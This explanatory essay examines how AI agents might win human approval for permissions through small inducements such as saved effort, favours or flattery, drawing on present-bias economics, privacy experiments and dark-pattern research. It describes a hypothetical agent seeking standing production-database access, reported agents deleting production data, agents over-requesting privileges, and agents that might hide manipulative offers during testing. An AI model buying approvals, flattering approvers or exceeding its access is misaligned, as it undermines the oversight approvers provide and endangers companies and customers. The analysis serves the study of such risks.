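# How AI agents can win human approval with small immediate benefits

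## What it means to obtain approval with a small benefit

An AI agent is a system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Many agents need a person's permission for some actions. An agent can get that permission by showing that the action is sound, deceiving the person or applying pressure. It can also offer an immediate benefit for agreeing, such as saved effort, praise, a quick result or a small reward. Such a benefit is an inducement when it makes approval more likely without making the action any better. Compliance-buying is the use of inducements to obtain approvals or permissions. Most of what researchers know about it comes from studies of people, websites and chatbots, and there is less evidence from agents at work.

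Suppose a coding agent is repairing a company's billing reports. Halfway through, it asks the engineer on duty for lasting access to the live production database, which holds customers' orders and payments. It adds that with this access the engineer will get no more permission prompts and can finish early. Everything in the request is true, but none of it helps the engineer judge whether the access is safe. The agent doesn't mention what it could delete or whether a copy of the data would work just as well.

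The case is invented, but real agents have deleted production data. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent built by the software company Replit had deleted data from a production database, which the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called "unacceptable". In April 2026, another coding agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and all the backups. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misread a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Neither account mentions a request sweetened with a small benefit, but both show the damage an agent can do when it has access to live data.

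### Agents, approvers and permissions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. Tools let a model do more than produce text, so a mistake can, for example, delete a database table.

The approver is the person whose permission the agent needs. Some approvers act for themselves. For example, someone who lets an agent sort a private photo folder mostly risks their own photos. Others, like the engineer in the database case, act for an employer and its customers, and those customers will never see the request.

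An approval is the act of saying yes, and a permission is what the agent may do afterwards. One approval can cover a single command or a whole class of commands for months. Michael and Roesner describe interfaces, modelled on mobile phones, that offer a choice of "Always", "Once" and "Never". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes choosing "Always" as collapsing many decisions into a single grant made in advance. The agent in the database case is asking for a grant like that, so one answer from the engineer today would cover commands that nobody has written yet.

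Developers have a person approve actions partly because the right answer varies with the user and the situation. Michael and Roesner give the example of a fixed rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. It would fail a traveller who books through a specialist service and one who never wants the details shared. Agents are also hard to predict. The same request can lead to different actions on different occasions, and a language model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from text that somebody has planted in a web page or a file. Inspecting the finished work is not enough either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the resulting code.

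The usual arrangement is runtime approval, in which the agent pauses until a person decides. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found it in 15 production systems, making it one of the two most widely deployed kinds of control in the industry. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed the default on several plans of its coding agent, Claude Code, so that an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7 on the 10-point scale of harm that the company used in its tests.

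The safeguard depends on approval meaning that a person with the relevant knowledge looked at the request and found it acceptable. An approval won with an early finish looks the same in the log, but it gives the company less reason to believe this happened.

### How inducement differs from other influence

With small changes to the database request, the agent would have been persuading the engineer with evidence instead. Suppose it had written that the access is read-only, covers two tables and expires on Friday, and had attached a log showing that this morning's backup restores without errors. Each item is relevant to what might go wrong, and the engineer can check it.

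If the agent had written that the security team had already signed off, when nobody had asked them, it would have been deceiving the engineer. The original request contains no falsehood, but true statements can also mislead. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes technically true statements and selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression. If the agent dwells on the early finish so that the engineer will overlook the power to delete, the request is both an inducement and a deception. A pure inducement would still make an approver who knew all the facts somewhat more likely to approve.

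A threat makes refusal worse, while an offer makes agreement better. For example, an agent makes a threat if it tells an engineer that, unless it gets access, it will drop the task and tell the engineer's manager who held it up. The two can be hard to tell apart because the answer depends on the baseline for comparison. Offering to end approval prompts is a favour if they are an ordinary part of the product, but closer to a threat if the agent caused them by splitting its work into needless small requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes continual nagging among the tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation.

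A benefit is an inducement to approve only if the approver has to say yes to get it, as when the engineer can finish early only by approving the request. Many things that save an approver effort don't meet this condition. A prompt that shows the exact command and the affected tables speeds up the decision whether the answer is yes or no. A dialog is also neutral if choosing "Never" ends the prompts just as "Always" does.

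Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, and the encyclopedia sorts most accounts of it into three rough groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. The database request doesn't fit any of them well, because the engineer can see the offer and think it over, doesn't have to believe anything false, and isn't penalized for refusing. It fits better with the philosopher Moti Gorin's proposal that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Whether an inducement is wrong is a separate question, and many are surely harmless.

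### The working test

A reasonably good test is whether the approver, thinking only about the merits, would have approved without the benefit. If the engineer would have granted the access anyway, the early finish did not obtain the approval, even though the agent offered it. If the engineer would have refused or granted narrower access, the benefit obtained the permission. The test concerns how the approval came about, so the answer is the same whether the access turns out fine or leads to a lost database.

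The merits of a request are whatever bears on whether the action should go ahead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a decent list for software, based on interviews with 18 practitioners and then a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 81.3% were more likely to agree when the access had clear bounds, and 67.3% were less likely to agree when the request did not match the task. More than half said they would never grant administrator rights over the machine. The database request is weak by these standards because the access has no end date, repairing some reports hardly requires permanent access, and the agent has not explained what it could change.

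The test draws on a contrast that philosophers have studied for other purposes. Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, discuss an evil demon who threatens to torture you unless you admire it. The threat may well give you a reason to want to admire the demon, but it doesn't make the demon admirable. On one proposal, reasons of the right kind come from the object of an attitude (here, the demon's qualities), while reasons of the wrong kind come from the advantages of having the attitude. If we apply this distinction to approving the access, the Friday expiry is a fact about the access itself, while the engineer's chance to finish early is mostly a fact about approving it.

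The analogy fails in one important respect. People find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to admire a demon or believe a claim just because they would benefit, but they can more easily act for that reason. Gertken and Kiesewetter observe that if the demon demands an incorrect chess move, you have an excellent reason to make it and no special difficulty acting on that reason, though the move remains incorrect. Clicking "Always" is like making that move. An engineer cannot simply decide to believe that the access is safe because it is four o'clock, but can still click, so a small benefit can win the approval without changing the belief.

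Applying the test requires separating the benefits of the action from those the approver gets for agreeing. Accurate reports and correct customer bills are benefits of the action, so an agent that mentions them is arguing on the merits. The early finish looks like a benefit to the approver, but it could also count as a merit, because an engineer's time costs the company money. An engineer who reasons that forty interruptions would take two hours, and that read-only access for the afternoon is worth the risk, is weighing the merits, while one who just wants to be home by five is not. The agent's remark could encourage either line of thought.

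Gertken and Kiesewetter also review a proposal from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who holds that reasons of the right kind are those that everyone engaged in an activity shares because they are engaged in it. One way to apply this to a permission request is to ask which benefits would still count for a colleague with the same duties who would see none of the prompts and would go home at the usual hour either way. The two hours saved for the company would still count, but the free evening would not. Sorting permission requests does not require a finished theory of reasons, so this test is useful even though no proposal in the debate has gained wide acceptance and this one will probably give the wrong answer now and then.

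When people act only for themselves, a personal benefit is mostly a legitimate reason to approve. Somebody who runs an agent on a hobby project, for example, bears the risk and also gets the free evening. They can still give the evening too much weight, since people tend to favor what happens now over everything later (present bias).

### Three kinds of benefit

Payments and favours are the most obvious inducements. An agent with access to a budget might offer a credit or a discount. More likely, it would offer work, since that is what it has most of to give. For example, it could promise to write the engineer's overdue incident report once it gets access to the database. The report has nothing to do with the database, so the offer is easy to recognise as an inducement, and a company could forbid such offers with a one-sentence rule.

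Saved effort is harder to judge because it often comes with the permission itself, without the agent adding anything. Standing access does stop the prompts. One developer complained to Salerno and colleagues that an agent saves little time if its user must click something "every 10 seconds". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that over time people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. The relief is therefore real and often deserved. An agent that mentions it may only be describing the option accurately, and only the working test can show whether the user approved because of the mention.

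The third kind is praise. The agent could have opened by saying that the engineer plainly knows this database better than anyone and should not have to bother with routine checks. The engineer would get real pleasure from the compliment even if it were insincere. Such praise is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with, praise or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics begins with charming someone into wanting to please you. The encyclopedia also describes a case from medical ethics in which a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best option agrees to take it because doing so seems likely to improve the relationship with the doctor. The doctor also applies pressure by making clear that a refusal would be upsetting. An agent might have a milder version of this effect if it were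 warm after every approval and curt after every refusal.

### Habit and strategy

An agent might offer inducements because it has learned to, without any plan. Suppose people rated the agent's messages during training and approved requests slightly more often when the requests mentioned an easier afternoon. Training would then make such remarks more common. The agent would add the line about prompts because similar lines had won approval before, and it wouldn't need to think the engineer was tired or have any use for the access beyond the billing reports.

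For this to be a deliberate strategy, the agent would also need to have a goal that the access serves, expect that the engineer might refuse the request on its merits, and choose the benefit because it would tip the decision. Its offers would probably vary with the person, so it might mention finishing early to a tired engineer but compliment a vain one. It might make no offer when the request was strong enough to be approved without one.

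The evidence for the learned habit is much stronger than the evidence for the strategy, but overreach alone does not show which one caused it. Anthropic reports that Claude, asked inside the company to set up read-only access to billing, chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. The access was excessive in the same way as in the database case, but the report describes no inducement and no sign of a scheme. An agent that picks the broadest role because it is sure to work would behave the same way.

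The engineer can't tell from the request whether the agent is acting out of habit or strategy, but the difference matters a great deal to whoever has to fix the agent. A habit should show up wherever requests resemble those in training, so testers have a fair chance of finding it and developers have a fair chance of training it away. An agent that makes such offers strategically could stop making them during tests. Several of the definitions of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia also require that the manipulator act intentionally, so an agent that offers early finishes out of habit might well fall outside them, even though the company would still have handed over its database so that an engineer could finish early.

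## Why people accept small benefits now in exchange for later risks

An engineer who gives an agent lasting access to a database to finish early benefits within the hour, while any damage will come days or months later, if at all. Economists usually say people accept such trades too readily because of present bias, the extra weight people give to the present. Many experiments have found this bias, but in most it is fairly mild. It can change a close decision, but it can't by itself explain why a fifth of the people who saw an offer of one cent to run an unknown program on their own computers did so. Trust, and the fact that some of the harm falls on other people, probably explain more of that.

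### The beta-delta model

Ordinary discounting reduces the value of future benefits at a steady rate. Someone might value a benefit tomorrow at 99% of the same benefit today, and a benefit the day after at 99% of that. Economists write this factor as δ (delta). A person with a low δ is impatient but consistent, meaning they don't change their plans just because a date has come closer. Real people often do, as when someone plans on Sunday to check a long contract on Monday, then decides on Monday that Tuesday would be better.

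The beta-delta model, which the economist David Laibson brought into wide use in 1997, captures this with a second factor, β (beta), that applies to everything except the present. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, write the value of a series of outcomes in essentially this form:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad things are now, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are how good or bad they are in the next three periods. If β is 1, only ordinary discounting applies. If β is 0.6, every later period loses a further 40% of its weight, whether it is tomorrow or next year.

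Suppose that approving a request brings a benefit b immediately and an expected loss c one period later. The person approves when b is greater than βδc. For example, suppose approving saves 3 minutes of checking now but carries a 2% risk of a mistake that will take 240 minutes to repair tomorrow. The expected loss is 2% of 240, or 4.8 minutes. A day is short, so δ can be 1. A person with a β of 1 compares 3 minutes with 4.8 and refuses. If β is 0.6, the loss feels like 0.6 × 4.8, or 2.88 minutes, so the person approves.

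Now suppose the second person gets the same question a day earlier. Both the saving and the repair are then in the future, so β reduces them to 1.8 and 2.88 minutes, and the person refuses. This reversal is the usual sign of present bias. A person who just thinks repairs are unlikely would approve on both days.

A single approval of this kind loses the person an expected 1.8 minutes, which hardly matters. Over fifty approvals, the person saves 150 minutes but can expect 240 minutes of repairs, a net loss of 90 minutes. Experience may not correct the habit. If the risks are independent, about 36% of people who give fifty such approvals would never need a repair, so they would see only the time saved.

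In 1999 Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used the model to distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, from naive people, who don't. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.6 knows on Monday that they will approve on Tuesday, and would rather not. They may want to bind themselves, for example with a rule written in advance, and might even pay to do so. If they have no way to bind themselves, they will still approve, because knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. A naive person expects to refuse on Tuesday, sees no need for a rule, and then approves. They can treat each of the fifty approvals as an exception.

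Researchers have not settled how much of their own present bias people foresee. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 people for seven weeks as they chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages. People took on 10–12% fewer tasks when they had to do them immediately than when the work was in the future, which implies a β of 0.83. Their predictions of their own choices gave little sign that they foresaw this difference. Cerrone (2026) reports a newer experiment in which people chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate. They had predicted 10% fewer, so they foresaw most of the effect.

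### How strong the bias is

The β of 0.6 in the worked example is lower than most estimates. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the technical name for the beta-delta model). After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker for effort than for things people consume.

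Imai and colleagues had previously combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that all used the same method, in which people divide money or work between an earlier and a later date. The average β was close to 1 for money and between about 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. They also found signs that researchers were somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias. Correcting for this raised the effort figure to between 0.90 and 0.93.

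In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) gave people choices about both money and work, and found very little inconsistency about money but considerably more about work. A likely reason is that people enjoy money when they spend it, not when they receive it. Someone with savings can buy the same lunch today whether a dollar arrives now or next week, but anyone doing a tedious task feels the tedium at the time. These results suggest that an agent that spares its approver some dull checking offers a more tempting benefit than a cash credit of the same value. Praise, which people enjoy as they read it, may be even more tempting, though that is a guess.

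The estimates also imply that present bias of the usual size changes only close decisions. A person accepts a saving of 3 minutes now only if the expected later cost is below 3/β minutes, which is 3.2 minutes for a β of 0.938, 3.6 for 0.83 and 4 for 0.75. Someone with any of these values would refuse the request in the worked example, because approving it requires a β below 0.625. If someone approves a request whose expected cost is ten times what it saves, there is almost certainly another reason.

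Approvals might bring out a stronger bias than these averages suggest, because clicking "approve" has an immediate and certain effect. In most experiments, people make many choices and the researcher carries out one at random, so each choice probably won't count. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) tested whether this matters. Workers divided 360 small counting tasks between two workdays a week apart, once two days before the first workday and again on that day. The estimated β was 0.895, an ordinary result, when each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect, but 0.281 when the decision was certain to take effect.

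At that value, a person would accept almost 11 minutes of expected repairs to save 3 minutes now, and the request in the worked example would not be a close decision. But this is one experiment, and its estimate is far below the averages in both meta-analyses. The workers also knew exactly how much work they were putting off, whereas an approver usually faces a small chance of a large repair. Repeating the experiment with that kind of risk would be worthwhile.

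Imai and colleagues mention an experiment in which delaying a payment by only a few hours substantially reduced present bias. If the same holds for approvals, an engineer should be much less tempted by an agent's promise to save them time next week than by the chance to stop checking now.

### Temptation or uncertainty

Alessandro Acquisti applied this reasoning to privacy in a 2004 paper on electronic commerce and immediate gratification. People say they value privacy, yet they give away personal data for very little. Present bias offers one explanation for why people who sincerely care about privacy still fail to protect it. They get the discount or service at once, while any harm from the disclosure is far off. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, recalls an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed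 to give their full name and address for a loyalty card.

Cofone thinks the cause is uncertainty rather than temptation. People who disclose data don't know who will receive it, what they will do with it, or how likely any harm is. Even without temptation, such uncertainty can produce the reversals that economists treat as a sign of present bias. For example, if a company that might go bankrupt offers you $100 now or $150 in a year, and you have no idea how likely bankruptcy is, you might well take the $100. If the choice is instead between $100 in three months and $150 in fifteen, you might prefer to wait for the $150, because a company that survives the first three months is probably one of the sounder ones.

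To separate the two explanations, Cofone recruited 357 people and offered them a $7 Starbucks voucher if a promotational website published their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it did not. They could also wait a week to decide, after an email told them more about the website. Waiting took $1 off the voucher for one group, and deciding at once took $1 off for another. People who fear temptation should pay to lock in the private voucher, while people who lack information should pay to wait. In the first group, 17 of 118 people (14.4%) paid to wait, and in the second, 12 of 120 (10%) paid to lock in their privacy. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment and that uncertainty was the main influence.

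The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The two results differ by five people, which chance could easily produce. Cofone gives more weight to a larger shift, from 21.8% of people waiting when both options were free to 60.8% when deciding at once cost a dollar. But in the second group, waiting also brought a voucher worth a dollar more, which is reason enough to wait. The vouchers went out a week after the email, so there was little immediate reward to tempt anyone. And, as Cofone acknowledges, naive people would not pay for commitment however tempted they were.

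Uncertainty still matters because the beta-delta rule requires a value for c. An approver who cannot tell what a permission would allow does not have that value and may in practice use zero. Even a person with no present bias would then approve for almost any benefit.

### An unknown program for one cent

In the autumn of 2010, Christin, Egelman and colleagues tested how little money it takes to get people to grant a risky permission (*It's All About The Benjamins*). They offered workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, the chance to "get paid to do nothing". The workers had to download a program called the "Distributed Computing Client" and run it for an hour on a Windows computer. Nobody told them what it did. The program ran a timer and reported a few details of the system, including which other programs were open.

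Workers had to accept a consent form that described a research study. But the project it named did not exist, and the download came from a privately registered site with no visible link to a university, so a criminal could have posted the same task. The researchers reposted the task each week for five weeks, raising the payment each time, and nobody could be paid more than once.

| Payment | Viewed the task | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Share of viewers who ran it |
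|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% |

The 2,854 views led to 965 confirmed runs, though the true number may be higher because a firewall could have kept the program from reporting back. Raising the payment from one cent to ten made no real difference, but the increases at 50 cents and a dollar were both statistically significant.

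The researchers also tested a warning. Half of the downloads were of a version that requested administrator rights, which made Windows Vista and Windows 7 display a prompt asking whether to allow the program. The prompt had no measurable effect at any price. Some people never saw it because they used the older Windows XP or had switched the prompt off. Those who did see it had already accepted the task and downloaded the program, and they learned little new from it.

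Christin and colleagues suggest immediate gratification as one reason for the results, but this doesn't fit the results at the lowest payments. Even if people give later costs only 60% of their full weight (a β of 0.6), one cent now outweighs an expected later cost only if that cost is below 1.7 cents. The 64 people who ran the program for a cent must have expected almost no harm to themselves, or they had some motive other than the money. Present bias makes people give less weight to a later harm they have noticed, but not so little that they would ignore a serious one. The workers also had to wait an hour before they could claim the payment, so the money was not quite immediate.

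Trust is a better explanation. On forums where workers discussed tasks, people rated this one as legitimate because the researchers paid on time and antivirus software didn't flag the program, though neither fact shows that a program is safe. As many as 79% of those who ran it had security software, which may have made them feel protected, but at least 16% already had malware on their machines. Only 17 people ran the program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates software from the real one, and some of them may have done so for reasons other than safety.

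Of the 513 workers who completed a survey after the experiment, about 70% understood that running unknown programs from the marketplace was dangerous. Respondents who had earned 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger higher (2.92 on a five-point scale) than those who had earned ten cents or less (2.43). The researchers conclude that higher pay attracted people who "should have known better". A simpler interpretation is that people who see a larger risk want more money to take it, as the rule predicts for any value of β, including 1.

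The researchers also changed the price from week to week instead of assigning people to prices at random. Tasks that paid 50 cents or more attracted more people and a different mix of them. The share of survey respondents from developed countries rose from 9.4% at one cent to 23.4% at a dollar. Some of the rise from 22% to 43% may therefore come from differences in who took part rather than from the effect of a higher price on a given person.

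The researchers also go too far in claiming that users attach no significant economic value to the security of their systems. More than half of the people who saw the dollar offer did not run the program, though some of them may not have been interested. The price people accept for something is also a poor measure of what it is worth to them. Cofone describes an experiment in which people asked, on average, more than five times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. In an earlier laboratory study that Christin and colleagues cite, most people who had installed free software bundled with spyware showed regret only after seeing a much more explicit notice. They evidently put some value on what they gave up, but hadn't known they were giving it up.

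### Pizza for friends' addresses

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) describes a randomized experiment. In the autumn of 2014, a student club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 of the 4,494 students signed up. The sign-up process asked all of them to list five friends. A random half also got a second question, which offered a free pizza and asked them to list three friends to share it with. Students had to give their friends' MIT email addresses, which the researchers could check against the university's directory. The researchers counted a student as protecting their friends' privacy if every address was invalid.

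Among the 1,543 students who answered both questions, 5% gave only invalid addresses when simply asked, and 2.5% did so when offered pizza. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the offer in much the same way as the others.

The pizza cut refusals in half, but that was a difference of only about 40 students, because around 95% complied without a reward. The two questions also differed in more than the reward. In the plain one, the organisers said they would send the student their friends' public Bitcoin addresses, while the other was about sharing a meal. Somebody who wants to eat pizza with three friends has a good reason to name real ones, whatever they think of privacy. The experiment suggests that a small treat can persuade some of the few people who would otherwise refuse, though the effect might be smaller if only the reward differed.

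The Bitcoin project also offers evidence about saved effort. Students chose one of four digital wallets, which the sign-up page listed in random order. When a wallet that worked like a bank account was listed first, 78% of students chose it, compared with 65% when it was listed lower. The share choosing Electrum, an open-source wallet that is harder for a government to track, rose from 8% to 12% when it was listed first. Half the students also saw a table comparing the wallets' strengths and weaknesses, but the order still mattered.

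*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, concludes that more information about privacy does not stop people from acting against their stated preferences.

Present bias could explain why the order of the wallets affected students' choices, since comparing wallets takes effort now and the privacy benefit comes later. Some students may also have seen little difference between the wallets, which would make taking the first one reasonable. That explanation is less convincing for students who had just rated privacy as very important, but they were as sensitive to the order as everyone else.

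Reassurance also affected students' privacy choices. A random half of the students read about an encryption method that protected their first message to the organisers but not their later transactions. Among students with bank-like wallets, those who read about it were 3.8 percentage points less likely to keep the wallet separate from an ordinary bank account, a step that makes spending harder for a government to trace. The effects on other privacy measures were too uncertain to say much about. The effect was modest, but the students' response resembles that of the workers who trusted a program because its makers paid on time.

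### Gifts that come before the request

A gift given before the request works differently, because the person keeps it whatever they answer. In *Trick with Treat* (2016), Christian Happ, André Melzer and Georges Steffgen had interviewers ask 1,208 people for their personal password. More than a third of those who received a small gift of chocolate revealed their password, and the share was higher when the chocolate came right before the question. The researchers explain this by reciprocity, the social norm that people should return a favour. Some people may have invented a password, so the true share could be lower.

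When people were asked the question, their answer could no longer affect whether they got the chocolate, so the beta-delta rule gives the chocolate no weight. But answering could still bring immediate relief from feeling ungrateful. An agent could create a similar feeling by writing the engineer's overdue incident report before asking for the database access. The engineer would get the report without having to agree to anything, so the offer would look more innocent than a trade. However, the interviewers in the experiment were human, and people may not feel the same debt to software.

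### When ignoring a risk makes sense

People who approve a request without checking it may also be right to do so. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours. The average loss is then 6 minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. A daily precaution that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

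Herley's real cases support the same conclusion. Fraud cost the payment company PayPal about $8.8 million in a year when it had 70 million active users. That is roughly 13 cents per user, or about one minute's pay at the American minimum wage. Browsers also warned people about faulty security certificates, but as far as Herley could determine, every such warning that users saw was a false alarm, so ignoring these warnings was not obviously a failure of self-control.

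The same reasoning can reverse the conclusion of the worked example. If the risk of a mistake is 1% instead of 2%, the expected repair takes 2.4 minutes, so saving 3 minutes is worth it even for someone with a β of 1. An outsider who calls the approval a mistake relies on a risk estimate that the approver may not share. Someone who has approved hundreds of similar requests without trouble has evidence that the risk is low, but little evidence about rare disasters.

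Herley's argument is strongest for small losses spread over many people, and weakest where one approval can do great damage. Suppose, for illustration, that one careless approval in 10,000 leads to a 30-hour outage, the length of the one that followed the deletion of PocketOS's database. If the outage stops one person's work, the expected loss from each careless approval is about 11 seconds of work, so a 3-minute check wastes time. If it stops the work of 100 people, the expected loss is 18 minutes, so skipping the check is a bad decision for the group, though it may still be a good one for the person who approves.

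### Costs that fall on someone else

A person who will not have to repair the damage may approve even with no present bias. Let s be the share of the cost that the approver bears or cares about as if it were their own. They approve when b is greater than sβδc. In the worked example, someone with a β of 1 who counts 60% of the cost weighs it at 2.88 minutes, the same as someone with a β of 0.6 who counts all of it. Both approve, and nobody could tell from the approval alone whether the person was present-biased or counted only part of the cost.

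Because s and β are multiplied, two mild effects can together produce a bad decision. A person with a β of 0.83 who counts the whole cost feels it as about 4 minutes and refuses. A person without present bias who counts 70% of the cost feels it as 3.4 minutes and also refuses. A person with both traits feels it as 2.8 minutes and approves. Present bias may do most of its harm in offices this way, since the person who approves a request often doesn't deal with the consequences.

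Other people also bore much of the risk in the experiments. MIT students gave away their friends' addresses for a pizza, which they presumably shared with those friends. Herley notes that American banks reimburse nearly all the money customers lose to online fraud, and that federal rules limit a customer's liability to $50 if they report the loss promptly. Christin and colleagues point out that criminals who hijack computers try not to disturb the owners, because they want the machines for attacks on others. An owner who rents out a computer for a dollar may therefore have judged their own risk quite accurately but ignored the risk to everyone else. The wallet choices are an exception, because the students mainly risked their own privacy.

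Asking people in advance would help to separate these explanations. Someone with present bias should refuse when asked the day before but approve when asked on the day. Someone who ignores other people's losses, or who thinks the risk is tiny, should approve both times. Neither the one-cent experiment nor the pizza experiment included this comparison, so neither can show that present bias influenced people's choices. The experiments on tedious tasks do include it, and the people in them face the consequences of their own delay, so they are much better evidence for the bias. However, they test how people schedule work and don't ask anyone to give permission.

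A more direct experiment would keep the request and the benefit the same and change only who has to do the repair. If approvals rose sharply when the repair passed to a colleague, impatience could not explain the increase. In the database case, the engineer who approves the request gets a free evening, while the company and its customers would bear most of the loss. If another engineer is on call that night, that engineer would have to do the repair.

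## Interface and conversation designs that steer people towards agreement

When the organisers of the MIT Bitcoin project put a wallet at the top of the list, more students chose it, though nobody had paid them to or told them anything false about it. Designers can shape almost any choice by deciding which option comes first, how many clicks each one takes and how often to ask again. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not make if they were informed and unhurried. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it difficult for them to express their preferences, or manipulate them into acting.

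That definition includes both tricks and nuisances. A trick works because the person believes something false, such as that a button only completes a purchase. A nuisance works even on someone who fully understands the situation, because refusing is tiresome. If a design would still make agreement more likely when the person knew all the facts, it works through effort or reward, and we can learn something about inducement from it.

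### Effort, reward and false belief

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. If an app shares its users' data unless they untick a box, leaving the box ticked saves them a few seconds and a decision. People who know about a default accept it mostly to avoid the effort of changing it, though some may also take it as a recommendation. A default also works on people who haven't noticed it, because they don't know they have agreed to anything.

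Cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a website track them, often make refusing harder than agreeing. According to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the "accept" button is the most eye-catching option and often blocks what the visitor came to see. Rejecting some cookies often requires visitors to go through several screens and choose between deliberately confusing options. The confusing wording relies on visitors making mistakes, but the extra screens would put off even those who understood every word. Accepting also brings an immediate reward because the page becomes readable.

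The approval rule in the previous section can include this extra effort. If refusing takes extra effort k, a person approves when the immediate benefit b plus k is greater than sβδc, the expected later loss as it feels now. In the worked example, someone with no present bias who bore the whole loss refused, because approving would save 3 minutes but lose an expected 4.8 later. If refusing also takes 2 minutes of extra screens, approving saves 5 minutes, which is more than 4.8, so the same person approves.

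Extra screens that add two minutes to saying no have the same effect on the decision as saving two minutes by saying yes. But anyone who still refuses loses two minutes. If the designer added the screens to discourage refusals, they are closer to a threat than to an offer.

Repeated asking uses a different imbalance, since a "no" lasts only until the next request but a "yes" may last for years. If a person has a 10% chance of agreeing to each request and the answers are independent, five requests give a 41% chance of at least one "yes". The true figure is likely to be lower, because real answers are not independent and someone who objects on principle will probably refuse all five times. But each new request also gives the person another reason to agree, which is to stop being asked, and this works even if the person believes nothing false.

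The design closest to inducement is a reward tied to consent, such as a discount for handing over an email address. It can work on people who know exactly what they are giving up, but companies may combine it with a trick. AARP's *Amazon Misled Customers Into Prime Subscriptions, FTC Says* describes a 2019 British ruling about a grey box on Amazon's checkout page that promised "free one-day delivery". The Advertising Standards Authority found that Amazon had not made clear that clicking the box also started a trial of Prime, its paid membership. Only shoppers who knew about the trial and still clicked for the delivery would have been responding to the reward alone.

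### An experiment on declining an unwanted plan

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested how much such designs change what people agree to. They told a representative sample of American consumers that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan. They then randomly assigned people to a control group, a group with mild dark patterns or a group with aggressive ones. The groups differed in what a person had to do to decline the plan.

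People who saw the mild designs were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled in the plan as those in the control group, who could easily decline it. People who saw the aggressive designs were almost four times as likely to stay enrolled as the control group.

All three groups started out enrolled, so these differences show the effect of the added obstacles, not of the default. The researchers told everyone about the enrolment, so it's unlikely that most people kept the plan simply because they didn't know about it. Some may still have misunderstood how to decline, so the experiment doesn't measure effort alone. It is fairly good evidence that making refusal harder gets more people to agree, but it provides little evidence about the effect of rewarding agreement, because nobody received a reward for keeping the plan.

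Only the aggressive designs provoked a strong backlash. Luguri and Strahilevitz infer that companies can make substantial profits from mild designs, since these win extra sales without angering customers. Less educated people were also significantly more susceptible to the mild designs than better educated people. An agent that made approval slightly easier than refusal might likewise win many permissions before anyone complained, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that its requests were fair.

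### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how it enrolled people in Prime and how it let them cancel. Membership cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. Amazon took in $25 billion a year from these fees, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023).

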